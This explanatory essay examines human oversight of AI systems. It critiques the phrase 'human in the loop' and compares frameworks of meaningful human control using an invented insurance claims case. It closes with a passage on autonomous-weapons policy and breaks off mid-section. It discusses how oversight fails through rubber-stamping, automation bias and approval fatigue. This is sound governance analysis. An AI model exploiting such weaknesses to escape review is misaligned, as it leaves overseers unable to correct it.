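# Human Control of AI at Work: Replacing "Human in the Loop" with Concepts Fitted to the Setting

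## What "human in the loop" means and why the phrase is disputed

"Human in the loop" is a common name for an arrangement in which a person takes some part in a process that a machine otherwise carries out. If an insurer tells its customers, "Our AI system assesses every claim, with a human in the loop," they learn little more than that a person is involved. That person may be an experienced claims handler or a new temp, and may decide whether the insurer pays, how much it pays, or only whether the refusal letter is polite. Customers also cannot tell whether the person reads the whole file or just looks at a score, how long they have for each claim, or whether they may overrule the system without asking a manager.

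"Human in the loop" loosely means any human involvement in an automated process, but in the strict sense it means that no output takes effect without a person's contribution. Much of the dispute arises because a company can mean the loose sense and let its customers assume the strict one.

Even people who build these systems use the phrase in different ways. In March 2025 the news site Axios, in *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now*, looked at technology leaders' promises that there would always be humans in the loop and described several arrangements the phrase can cover. Sometimes the human is simply the user who gives a chatbot its instructions. Sometimes the software stops at a sensitive step and the user takes over, as when OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator needed a password or card number. In other cases, staff check finished work. Axios also mentioned the people who label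 training data and score a model's answers, who do their part before the system is put to use.

### Where the phrase came from

In control engineering, a loop is a circuit in which a sensor measures something, a controller compares the measurement with a target, an actuator changes the world, and the sensor measures again. A thermostat closes such a loop without human help. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, studied what happens when a person sits one level above the circuit. He defined supervisory control as an arrangement in which an operator programs the machine from time to time and keeps receiving information from it, while a computer closes the inner loop by itself. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a drawing that Sheridan and his co-authors published in 1978, in work on remotely operated undersea vehicles. It shows a sensor-actuator circuit extended to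 run through a person, and Wilson and colleagues think it may be one of the earliest pictures of its kind.

Aviation researchers adopted the image of the loop as cockpits became more automated. In 1991, Charles Billings of NASA described "management by consent", in which the automation starts a new phase of the flight only after the pilot agrees. In 1995, Endsley and Kiris studied the "out-of-the-loop" problem, in which people perform badly when they suddenly have to take over from automation they have been watching.

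Writers on weapons turned the phrase into a classification. In a 2012 report for Human Rights Watch, Bonnie Docherty separated weapons that fire only on a human command (in the loop), weapons that a human can stop (on the loop), and weapons that need no human action (out of the loop). "On the loop" has since spread to other fields, where it describes a person who can stop or change the output of a process that otherwise runs without them. "Out of the loop" has a different meaning in aviation, where it describes a pilot who has lost track of the aircraft, even if the pilot still has full authority over it.

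In machine learning, the phrase also refers to people who label data or correct a model's output so that engineers can improve the model. These people may influence thousands of later decisions without having the power to stop any of them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that all these meanings now apply to the user of an AI agent, a program that carries out many steps on its own. Developers expect the user to prevent harm, as a pilot would, and to authorise serious actions, as a weapons operator would. The user's clicks may also become training data.

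### Levels of automation

Sheridan and William Verplank also drew up a ten-level scale of automation in the 1970s. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gives the version most people now cite. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 2 it offers a full set of options, at level 3 a shorter list, and at level 4 a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. From level 7 up it acts without waiting. It always informs the human at level 7, does so on request at level 8, and does so at its own discretion at level 9. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human.

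A company could tell an auditor that it has a human in the loop at either level 5 or level 6, and on a screen the two may differ by one word on a button. Suppose a system prepares 300 refunds and the clerk reviews 200 of them before lunch. At level 5 the clerk is a gate, a step the process cannot pass without a person, so the remaining 100 customers wait for their money. At level 6 the clerk holds a switch, a power to interrupt a process that runs by default, so the company pays the remaining 100 refunds without anyone having looked at them once the time for a veto runs out.

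A known weakness of the scale is that it has a single dimension, so more automation always means less human control. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens dealt with part of the problem by applying levels separately to four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The separation matters in ordinary office software. If a program cuts a list of 1,000 candidates to 20, the recruiter who picks freely from those 20 appears to be in charge, but their final approval has no effect on the 980 people the software rejected. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published level descriptions more seriously than he had expected. The levels also don't cover whether the person giving approval knows the work or has time to do it.

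### Whether there is a loop at all

Wilson and colleagues want writers to stop using "human in the loop" for most of the systems now described that way. Their argument starts from the engineering sense of a loop, a circuit in which information comes in from sensors and instructions go back out to actuators, so that the path returns to where it began. The everyday sense is much weaker. A colleague who offers to keep someone "in the loop" will pass on information but does not normally expect anyone to act on it.

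Wilson and colleagues then turn to systems that score, rank or sort people. Such a system draws data from many places to produce a result, but the result does not routinely return to those places, so there is no loop for a human to be in. They argue that the phrase "human in the loop" offers reassurance of control over arrangements that may provide only information, or less. They call this practice humanwashing, by analogy with greenwashing, because it presents a product in the best light and leaves out awkward facts. They accept that interactive machine learning has a real loop, in which people give feedback, the model changes, and people respond to the changed model. But they add that these systems are nowhere near use in consequential decisions, and that nobody designed a learning loop to provide oversight.

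Wilson and colleagues themselves read Endsley and Kiris as writing mainly about an information loop, which complicates this argument because it means the weaker sense was already respectable in aviation research thirty years ago. The claim that decision systems contain no loop also fits a credit score better than an AI agent. An agent may propose a command, wait for the user's answer, act on it, read the result and propose the next command, so the user's instruction does go back to the machine.

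And a poor metaphor does not make a term useless. No fire threatens a computer network, yet "firewall" serves network engineers perfectly well, because they agree on what it refers to. The same can happen with "human in the loop" wherever a setting has fixed the meaning. Todoist's *Add Human in the Loop to your automation*, a help page for users of a to-do list application, applies the label to a confirmation step: before the automation archives or deletes many items at once, it pauses and waits for the user to pick an option. Magical's *Human intervention and review*, a guide for people who set up office agents, reserves "human-in-the-loop" for cases where a human approves before anything happens. It has a separate name, "supervised autonomy", for agents that act at once and leave a log for someone to review within hours or a day. Temporal, which makes software for running long multi-step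 programs, even settles what silence means in its sample agent. If nobody approves a risky action before the time limit, the program cancels it. (At level 6, silence would have let it through.)

For developers who work with one of these products, the phrase is short and exact because the manual explains it. The insurer's customer has no such manual. The phrase is therefore defensible within a setting, but not in press releases, procurement documents and laws, which also address people outside it. Even within the setting, the phrase specifies little more than the order of events. Todoist's sample question, for example, is "Delete 12 completed tasks?" Users can refuse and can take as long as they like to decide, but they may not know which twelve tasks they would be deleting.

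Wilson and colleagues argue more convincingly when they ask for evidence than when they discuss the metaphor. They suggest that anyone who meets the phrase should find out whether it refers to training or to live decisions, what effect the human is supposed to have, and whether any work demonstrates that effect. They cite a meta-analysis in which human-AI combinations did worse on average than the better of the two alone. If the human has no evident effect, they consider the claim probable humanwashing. That conclusion is a little hasty, since an employer that has never measured its reviewers' effect may still have good reviewers. But it seems right to put the burden of proof on whoever makes the claim.

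### What monitoring does to the person who monitors

There are long-standing reasons to doubt that the effect will occur. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about operators of industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. She observed that designers may regard the operator as unreliable and automate whatever they can. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, usually watching the system and taking over when it fails.

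Taking over goes badly because skills decay when people do not use them. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with a few actions, while a novice overshoots and makes it swing around the target. An expert who has only been watching may now perform like a novice. The operator also lacks a current sense of what the process is doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get this sense. An operator who must step into a failing automatic process has no time to do so, even though the plant is behaving strangely and the job demands more skill than usual.

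Monitoring is no easier, since laboratory studies had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Alarms help, but someone still has to notice when an alarm is broken. Managers can make operators write down readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge's most serious objection is that monitoring the computer's decisions is "an impossible task". The company installed the computer because it makes these decisions faster than the operator and takes more into account, so even an alert operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, using the same judgement that the company had thought inadequate.

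Bainbridge still saw a role for operators in automated plants. She thought a plant should shut itself down if stopping is cheap. If a failure unfolds within seconds, the plant needs a reliable automatic response, and engineers should not build the plant if they cannot provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable. In other cases, operators need practice, either on a simulator or by running the process by hand for part of each shift. The most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training because their operators hardly ever have to step in.

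Only some of this applies to desk work. The problem of checking a machine that is supposed to know better carries over completely. But a claims handler with a stack of finished files does not have to keep the state of a chemical reactor in mind, and reviewing a new case every two minutes is different from taking part in a vigilance experiment. Mitchell and colleagues think the other problems are returning with AI agents. They describe "approval fatigue", in which users who must approve one request after another stop paying close attention to what they approve.

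Desk work also has its own problem, automation bias, which is psychologists' term for the tendency to follow an automated suggestion despite evidence against it (a commission error) or to miss what the system did not flag (an omission error). A claims handler makes a commission error when she refuses a valid claim because the system marked it as fraud, though the receipts are in the file, and an omission error when she pays a false claim because no warning appeared. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviews studies that found automation bias in experts as well as lay people, and that it persists after training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output.

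### When the law asks for a human

Green examined whether lawmakers had taken any of this into account. He sorted 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other official texts on human oversight of government algorithms by type of requirement. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, and the best known of these is Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. Fourteen require that officials keep the discretion to depart from the algorithm. Seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

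Green found problems with each demand. An agency can escape a rule against "solely" automated decisions by adding a person who rubber-stamps them. People already have discretion in most high-stakes settings and tend to use it badly. Police officers in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were. When American judges overrule risk scores, they frequently do so to detain people whose scores favored release, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Green also found that none of the policies defines "meaningful". The texts suggest that the official should understand the algorithm, but in several experiments explanations led people to trust wrong recommendations more.

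Green also argues that such rules do harm by making a bad system look safe enough to adopt. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, because judges keep their discretion. The court also reasoned that the score had not changed the sentence in that case. Green replies that a score has no purpose unless it changes some sentences, and if it does, it needs to be good enough for the job even when a judge makes the final decision.

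The rules also shift blame down to the people who use the system. After Detroit police arrested a Black man based on a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the software blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Although the officers could have investigated properly, Green holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they had chosen to give officers that system.

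Some of Green's evidence is open to argument. Whether judges' extra detentions are harmful depends partly on one's view of how many people courts should detain, although the racial gap does not depend on that view. Green also reports a study of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. People can therefore sometimes provide effective oversight, and his proposal allows for it. Before an agency uses an algorithm, he would require it to justify the algorithm in writing, produce evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works, and obtain public review and approval.

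The three groups of policies in Green's survey center on the words "solely", "discretion" and "meaningful". None of these words refers to a loop, yet the policies fail in the way that Wilson and colleagues criticize, so banning the word "loop" would not solve the problem.

The term "meaningful" is also used in arms control. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by a British organisation that works to prevent harm from weapons, called for a duty in international law to keep individual attacks under "meaningful human control", which is roughly enough control to keep a system answerable to human reasons and its conduct attributable to people. The phrase probably entered the debate through this paper, as UNIDIR, the United Nations' institute for disarmament research, credits the concept to Article 36. The word "meaningful" was there because, as Article 36 (2015) told British members of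 parliament, control must amount to more than a person pressing a button when a computer tells them to. UNIDIR noticed that other people soon used the phrase without the words "over individual attacks". Some took it to mean control over a weapon system and others control over its critical functions, so UNIDIR urged everyone who used the phrase to state what the human was supposed to control.

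## General definitions of human control and the case for local ones

Researchers have proposed several definitions of human control meant to apply in any setting, whether the system drafts letters or steers a car. One well-known definition is based on the link between a system's behaviour and human reasons. Another lists what the person supervising a system needs. A more recent one is based on what would happen if that person did nothing.

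An invented case makes them easier to compare. Suppose an insurer uses a system that reads each claim, drafts a decision to pay or refuse, and writes the letter. A claims handler must sign each letter before it goes out, and she may change any draft. She receives 300 drafts in an eight-hour day, which leaves 96 seconds for each if she takes no lunch break. If she spends ten minutes on each of ten difficult files, she has 79 seconds for each of the others. The insurer truthfully tells its customers that a person approves every decision.

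### Tracking and tracing

Many governments and campaigners agreed that weapons should stay under meaningful human control, but policymakers and designers lacked a detailed theory of what that meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, looked for a theory in the philosophy of free will. They borrowed from compatibilists, who hold that people can be responsible for their actions even if those actions have ordinary causes. Libertarians hold instead that responsibility requires a special human power to escape such causes. Machines lack that power, so on the libertarian view human responsibility might seem to end wherever a machine makes the decision.

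Their model is "guidance control", which the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza set out in 1998. To have guidance control over an action, a person must act on a mechanism that responds to reasons, meaning one that would, in a broad enough range of circumstances, lead them to act otherwise if they had a strong reason to. An agoraphobic person who sees someone in trouble outside may know that they ought to help and still be unable to leave the house, so their mechanism fails this test. The mechanism must also be the person's own, in the sense that they accept it as their way of deciding and accept that others will judge them by the results. For example, someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the result.

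Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven let the mechanism include software, screens and other people as well as one person's mind. They call their version of reason-responsiveness tracking: the system must respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software stand between a person and the outcome. The word comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a person knows something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. For example, a tennis fan might leave the room during a final and return after rain has stopped play, when the broadcaster is showing last year's final between the same two players. The fan sees Federer about to win and switches off, believing he will win this year's final. Federer does win it, so the belief is true, but the fan would have believed the same thing if he had lost. An image classifier can be right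 by accident in the same way. One that tells wolves from huskies by the snow in the background may score well but mistake a husky in the snow for a wolf.

The test also applies to the insurer. Suppose its policy excuses a late claim if the customer was in hospital. An auditor can give the system two copies of a late claim, identical except that one includes a letter from the hospital. If the system drafts a refusal both times, the software does not track that reason. The arrangement as a whole may still track it, because the handler is part of it and may find the letter. She is less likely to do so if the letter is on page 40 of the file and she has 96 seconds, so the auditor should run the test with the handler working under her quota.

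The ownership requirement becomes a condition called tracing. At least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. They need not be present when something goes wrong. A drunk driver may be unable to make responsible choices at the moment of a crash, but responsibility for the crash traces back to the earlier decision to drink and drive.

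Tracing requires one person to have both kinds of understanding. Suppose the engineers who built the insurer's system know that it misreads handwritten receipts, but assume that checking receipts is the handler's job. The handler accepts that it is her job but doesn't know about the problem. Each of them has only one kind of understanding, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would call the result a responsibility gap.

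However, one such person is enough, and it can be someone who doesn't handle individual claims. If the head of claims knows about the receipts, accepts the blame for errors and can stop the system, the condition holds even if the handler signs decisions without reading them. An auditor who looked only at tracing would learn who answers for the decisions but might never notice that the handler's signature is no evidence of review.

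Meaningful human control also does not guarantee that the insurer treats people decently. The insurer could set the system to refuse small valid claims because few customers appeal. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful human control while it serves bad goals. They give the example of a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war, and who is culpable because of that control. A consumer group might object that the relevant reason here is the customer's right to payment, not the insurer's profit. The theory allows for that argument. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call meaningful human control "context- and norm-dependent", because people first have to settle whose reasons count, which reasons those are, and how responsive the system must be. They expect a healthcare robot, for instance, to respond more readily to a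 user's distress than a robot in a shop.

### Properties that engineers can design for

In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) wanted requirements that an engineer could work with. Their group, which included engineering, computer science, philosophy, ethnography and design, brainstormed what tracking and tracing would require of a system and sorted the ideas into four properties, so the properties are based on argument, not experiments. They illustrate them with a partly automated car and a hiring system that scores candidates' recorded video interviews.

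Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues ask designers to define a "moral operational design domain" and keep the system inside it. Carmakers already specify the roads, weather and other conditions in which an automated car can operate. The moral domain adds the situations in which a system ought to operate. A hammer can be used as a weapon, for example, but that isn't an acceptable use. The insurer might decide in advance that its system may draft decisions about broken windows but not about deaths, even if it handles both equally accurately.

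People and software should also have compatible representations of the task and of each other's limits. In hiring, the employer, the candidates and the software may each use a different definition of "teamwork". The insurer would have the same problem if its system labelled statistically unusual claims "suspicious" and the handler took the word to mean that someone had found evidence of fraud.

For the handler, the most important property concerns the balance between ability, authority and responsibility. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues borrow a rule from Flemisch and colleagues, who study human-machine systems. Nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability:

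responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

Ability includes time and tools as well as skill. A manager may have the final say over who gets a job, but that authority is not enough for control if the manager merely signs off on the software's recommendations. The handler is in the same position. She has full authority because she may change any draft, and her name on the letter suggests that she is fully responsible. But her ability is limited to what she can find out in 96 seconds. The insurer could correct this mismatch by giving her fewer files or by making the manager who set the quota answer for the errors.

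The last property requires explicit links between the system's actions and human decisions. People who make morally significant decisions about the system should know at the time that they are responsible for what follows, and anyone starting from a wrongly refused claim should be able to find the decisions that led to it. If a manager lowered the score at which the system suspects fraud, there should be a record of the change with the manager's name on it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues admit that this may demand more than the original tracing condition, but they want a form of tracing that others can inspect. Such tracing would prevent the head of claims from denying after a scandal that she had known about the receipts.

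Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues believe that a system that completely lacks one of these properties is not under meaningful human control, and that a system with all four may still not be. Each property is also a matter of degree, so the insurer can dispute how much is enough. If a proper check takes ten minutes, the inequality shows a problem, but the insurer can reply that a proper check takes a minute and a half, and the four properties don't determine which estimate is right. The researchers think only a close study of the particular situation can establish how much of each property is enough.

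### What an overseer needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) focus on the person supervising the system rather than the system itself. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that overseers are effective if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power is the ability to establish a sufficient causal connection to the relevant part of the world. Someone who works beside a factory robot may need a stop button, while someone who oversees software that recommends university applicants may only need to be able to disregard its recommendations and report faults to the provider. A stop button that doesn't work is a "pseudo-option" and gives no causal power. Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of one's decision situation, including what the system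 is doing, what could go wrong and which action would prevent it.

Self-control means that the overseer can decide on any available course of action and follow it through. Overseers may lack it because they have hardly slept or, even when rested, because the job is too dull for anyone to stay attentive, as monitoring a fleet of driverless vehicles can be. To have fitting intentions, an overseer must want to reduce the risks while taking proper account of other people's interests. A racist who oversees university admissions may have plenty of power, knowledge and self-control, but use them to reject people of colour whom the system ranked highly.

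According to Sterz and colleagues, causal power, epistemic access and self-control are together enough to make a person morally responsible. They therefore describe effective oversight as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. If the handler cannot learn enough about a file to see that the draft is wrong, she is neither an effective overseer of that decision nor morally responsible for the mistake. The insurer then cannot admit that she had no time to check the file and still blame her for missing the mistake. This gives a philosophical basis to Green's complaint that oversight rules shift blame onto front-line staff. As with the drunk driver, one could ask whether she should have refused the quota, though an employee who needs the job has less choice about that than the driver had about drinking. Sterz and colleagues warn that courts may define responsibility differently.

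They also list sixteen factors that help or hinder an overseer, and several apply to the handler's work. Time pressure reduces epistemic access and, in extreme cases, causal power, since no one can use an override that is available for only a split second. Exhaustion reduces epistemic access and self-control, so she may read her 290th file less carefully than her tenth. Automation bias can eventually affect her intentions as well. If the drafts are fine for months, she may slip into what psychologists call learned carelessness and stop regarding the check as a real part of her job.

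Some measures could either help or hinder human control. If the handler has to justify her decisions, she may read more carefully. But if she has to file a report only when she changes a draft, she has a reason to sign doubtful drafts unchanged. Sterz and colleagues also mention showing people the system's output only after they have made up their own minds, which would protect the handler's judgement but would be hard to fit into 96 seconds.

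Some evidence suggests that these conditions belong together. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of moral responsibility in human oversight, participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and they perceived a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. But these findings concern how people felt, and people can be wrong about their own influence. The same caution applies to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and research into what makes jobs satisfying, and relates causal power to overseers who identify with their role and see their contribution as meaningful. A handler could feel all of that while the insurer's server discarded her corrections. Good job design may give her fitting intentions, but she has causal power only if her override works.

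The four conditions describe the handler's difficulty better than tracking and tracing do, because they separate her power to change a draft from her chance of knowing that she should. They reveal less about the decisions that customers receive, since she could be an effective overseer of a very bad system if she had ten minutes for each file, or an ineffective overseer of a system that rarely makes mistakes if she had 96 seconds. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much knowledge is "sufficient", because the same oversight may be effective in one context and not in another.

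### Gates and switches

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) calls being "in" or "on" a loop a poor metaphor and replaces it with the causal question of whether the process would effectively produce an output without the person's contribution. If it would not, the person is in the loop, as a gate. If it would, but the person can prevent, modify or override the output, the person is on the loop, with a switch. The two roles correspond to levels 5 and 6 of the automation scale.

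The handler's sign-off is a gate, even though she might sign anything, because a mandatory sign-off is a gate "however routine". If the insurer instead sent the letters at five o'clock unless she objected, she would have a switch.

Baum and Laux distinguish three ways of using a switch by their timing. Synchronous correction happens before an output takes effect, even if the delay is long. It would include the insurer holding all letters overnight and reviewing the whole batch before releasing them. In asynchronous correction, someone examines past decisions and has the system adjusted, as when a supervisor reads a sample of last week's letters. In anticipatory correction, people set limits before the system runs, for instance that it may never draft a refusal of a claim above £10,000, and revise them when they see how it behaves. A limit that nobody can revise is part of the design. Baum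 and Laux expect anticipatory correction to matter more for AI agents, which may act too fast and too often for anyone to check each action.

The scheme defines asynchronous correction by its effect on later decisions, so it has no obvious place for a supervisor who finds that a claim was wrongly refused last week and pays the customer after all. For an insurer, this is one of the most useful corrections available, because the customer still benefits from a late payment. In settings such as surgery, where nobody can undo the decision, the gap would hardly matter.

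Judgements also differ in how the person reaches them. In complementary intelligence, the human could in principle have formed the same judgement independently, like a judge who considers a risk score alongside her own view of the case. In hybrid intelligence, the human could not have formed it without the system's representations, like a surgeon who may see the boundaries of a tissue only through an augmented-reality display. Either kind of judgement can occur at a gate or at a switch. Baum and Laux describe an intensive care clinician who can override an early-warning system but learned from that same system what a patient in danger looks like. They regard this as precarious because overseers need some ability to assess a system independently of it.

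The words "in principle" are a problem for the handler. Her judgement counts as complementary because she could in principle read the whole file and decide the case unaided. But on an ordinary day, she reads the system's summary and never learns what it left out. Baum and Laux allow for degrees between the two kinds and treat where a given person falls as an empirical question. To be useful for the handler, the test would have to be based on what she could find out for herself in the time she has.

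Their most surprising claim is that human oversight always involves a switch. They define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared to monitor a process and intervene, and in a position to do so, in order to substantially reduce the risks that come from AI. In their view, this is a job done from outside the process, while a person whose action the process needs is one of its working parts. The handler's signature is therefore not oversight in itself. (They draw conclusions from this about European data protection and AI law.)

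The claim sounds odd because most people would say that a senior doctor who has to countersign a junior's prescriptions is overseeing the junior. Baum and Laux point out that the classification depends on which process one has in mind. The senior doctor is a gate for the prescriptions, but she holds a switch for the junior's work in general, which goes on without her and which she can step in to correct. The handler is also a gate for the letters. She could oversee the drafting of letters too, which continues whether or not she is watching, but she would need the training to notice that the system keeps misreading receipts and the power to have it paused. An insurer that offers her signature as proof of oversight should have to show that she has that training and power.

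One person can hold both roles, but they conflict, because a handler acting as a gate has to keep the letters moving, while an overseer should sometimes hold up all of them. Baum and Laux worry that people who are part of a process lose their critical distance from it and become more prone to automation bias, although they also get to know it well. Where nobody else can oversee the process, they suggest adding independent checks elsewhere in the organisation and designing the system to show where a person's decisions differ from an independent benchmark. The insurer could have a second handler decide ten of the 300 claims each day without seeing the drafts, and show both handlers where they disagreed. Baum and Laux think such measures reduce the conflict but do not remove it.

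Baum and Laux's taxonomy is the clearest of the three accounts, but it does not cover the quota. It classifies the handler as a gate whether she has nine seconds, 96 seconds or all day. They intend this, because they want to describe the arrangement first and leave the assessment of its quality to other standards. A few changes at the insurer show how little the three accounts overlap.

| Change at the insurer | Tracking and tracing | Four overseer conditions | Gate or switch |
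|---|---|---|---|
| The handler gets ten minutes for each file | Better tracking, if she finds reasons the software missed | Better epistemic access | Still a gate |
| Letters go out at five o'clock unless she objects | Worse tracking, if she does not reach every file | No causal power over files she does not reach in time | The gate becomes a switch |
| The software starts to take hospital letters into account | Better tracking | No change | Still a gate |
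| She earns a bonus for clearing the queue | Worse tracking, if she reads less | Less fitting intentions | Still a gate |
| The head of claims leaves, and nobody else knows about the receipts | Tracing fails | No change | Still a gate |

An insurer with good legal advice could pick whichever column looked best. "A person approves every decision" is a claim from the last column, but customers will probably take it as one from the other two.

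### One definition or many

Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, sees this variety as a problem. He argues that different interpretations of meaningful human control have made the field diverge, and that the workable frameworks from weapons and driving are too specific to use elsewhere. He reviewed work on defence, automated driving and healthcare, consulted six experts about related concepts, and derived nine principles for any autonomous system. They include tracking and tracing, a clear division of roles between human and machine, and redundancy, so that a single failure does not lead to disaster.

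Another of his principles separates proximal control, which people exercise close to the system's operation, from distal control, which designers, regulators and society exercise from further away. This distinction is helpful in the insurer's case. The manager who set the quota, the company that sold the software and the financial regulator may never see a claim, yet each influences the result more than the handler can in 96 seconds.

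Common terms have practical benefits. A customer can compare two insurers only if "review" means the same thing at both. A legislature cannot write a separate statute for every kind of office, and a court ruling about bank loans is more useful to people with insurance claims if both industries describe control the same way. Researchers need common terms too. Baum and Laux complain that even within computer science, "human in the loop" covers quite different arrangements.

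People in one field also overlook things that outsiders notice. Calvert, who works on transport, observed that Kwik's 2022 framework for weapons focuses on the operator and leaves out the many other people who influence what the weapon does. He might have missed this if weapons and transport researchers shared no vocabulary.

Whether Calvert's own framework works is less certain. He verifies it mainly by showing that it contains the principles he built it from, and he does not test it on a working system. He also says that the details of joint control between human and machine are too specific to each application to generalise, and that people must define and validate the relevant human reasons for each system. The insurer and its customers would disagree about those details.

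The opposing view is that a general concept misses what matters in practice. Calvert himself quotes Ekelhof, who wrote in 2019 about autonomous weapons that "abstract concepts are of little use if they ignore the operational context". Calvert's survey offers some support for this view. He found that the discussion in healthcare is mostly about who makes decisions, while operational control is a larger issue in other fields. He also found that nobody had yet developed an explicit framework for meaningful human control in healthcare, because a clinician was always clearly in charge.

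Meaningful human control is also ambiguous. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) tries to resolve one ambiguity in the existing work, and the insurer's case contains several more. The human could be the handler, the head of claims, an engineer, a regulator or the customer. That person could control the data the system learned from, the documents it receives, the letters it produces, or whether the insurer uses such a system at all. An honest insurer and a dishonest one could therefore both promise meaningful human control over claims and mean different things by it.

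Ekelhof calls for attention to context, which a general concept with local details could provide. Those who want a separate concept for each setting must make the stronger claim that people who do the work can state what control requires more precisely than is possible in any general theory. This seems plausible for claims handling. A "reviewed refusal" could mean a refusal sent only after a handler has had the complete file for at least ten minutes and has been free to pay the claim without asking a manager. A new employee would understand that definition on the first morning, and an auditor could check it against the logs, neither of which is true of "sufficient epistemic access".

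One objection to local terms is that they would fragment the field. If hospitals, banks and insurers each defined "review" for themselves, a law that used the word would have a different effect in each place. Something similar has already happened with "out of the loop", which means one thing in aviation and another in arms control. Separate names for the review of a refusal and the second reading of an X-ray would reduce the confusion, but they would not help a regulator decide which gives people better protection.

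A more serious objection is that companies would define control to suit themselves. The insurer could define a reviewed refusal as one that a handler has opened and signed, and it would then meet its own standard 300 times a day. This would be humanwashing of the kind Wilson and colleagues describe, with a new phrase and a written definition that makes it look rigorous.

A common reply is that different settings can share a general definition and each specify the details. The general accounts already leave room for this, because each uses terms that only someone who knows the setting can make precise, such as "relevant" reasons, "sufficient" knowledge and "fitting" intentions. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues expect detailed requirements to differ between fields but hope that a basic set of properties will hold across them. Calvert proposes that people in each field match his principles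 to their own constraints, decide where a human has to intervene, and test the result with practitioners, regulators and other stakeholders. In a hospital, a physician might have to approve an AI-generated diagnosis before treatment begins, and patients' groups might have a say in whether that arrangement is good enough.

The reply answers the concern about fragmentation fairly well. A regulator could ask an insurer and a hospital the same questions (whether anything happens without a person's approval, what that person sees, how long they have) and compare the answers, even though ten minutes may be plenty of time to review a claim for a broken window and dangerously little to assess a tumour. The questions would need occasional revision. The theory of meaningful human control did not include redundancy until Calvert found it in his review and added it, and work in other settings will probably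 reveal further omissions.

The shared skeleton does not stop companies from choosing convenient values. An insurer allowed to decide what counts as sufficient can fill in "96 seconds", and the number will look more respectable because it appears in a shared format. Choosing a sensible figure requires local knowledge, but the people who have the most of it often save money when the figure is low. So someone other than the insurer has to approve the number, and the insurer should have to support it with evidence, for example by showing how many wrong drafts its handlers catch in 96 seconds and how many in ten minutes.

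## Weapons targeting

Governments began to discuss human control of autonomous weapons in 2014 and still have not agreed on a definition of that control. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) says the most common description of such weapons comes from Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, which describes them as able to select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". One example is a drone that circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar, then dives into the radar.

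The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons with excessively injurious or indiscriminate effects. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the member states agreed on a mandate in 2013 and held informal expert meetings in each of the next three years. A formal group of governmental experts then took over. The 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement.

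Much of the argument concerns international humanitarian law, which applies in armed conflict. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians, must not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military advantage they expect, and must take precautions. These duties fall on people and states, so someone must be able to carry them out when a machine picks the target.

### Three formulas

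Campaigners such as Article 36 wanted "meaningful human control". The American directive has a different standard, which van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass (2025), in *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence*, quote as one of several national variants. Designers must build weapons that allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". The third formula, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", comes from the UN expert group's draft of December 2025, CCW GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025). (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapons systems.)

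"Meaningful" implies a minimum that applies to every weapon, although there is no agreement on what that minimum is. The directive's phrase, "appropriate levels", implies no minimum, since the appropriate level might be very low, and the plural implies that designers should expect more than one level. The phrase also doesn't specify what the level has to be appropriate to. "Context-appropriate" specifies that it is the circumstances in which people use the weapon. An investigator would need to know about the target, the surroundings and the time available to judge whether control was sufficient.

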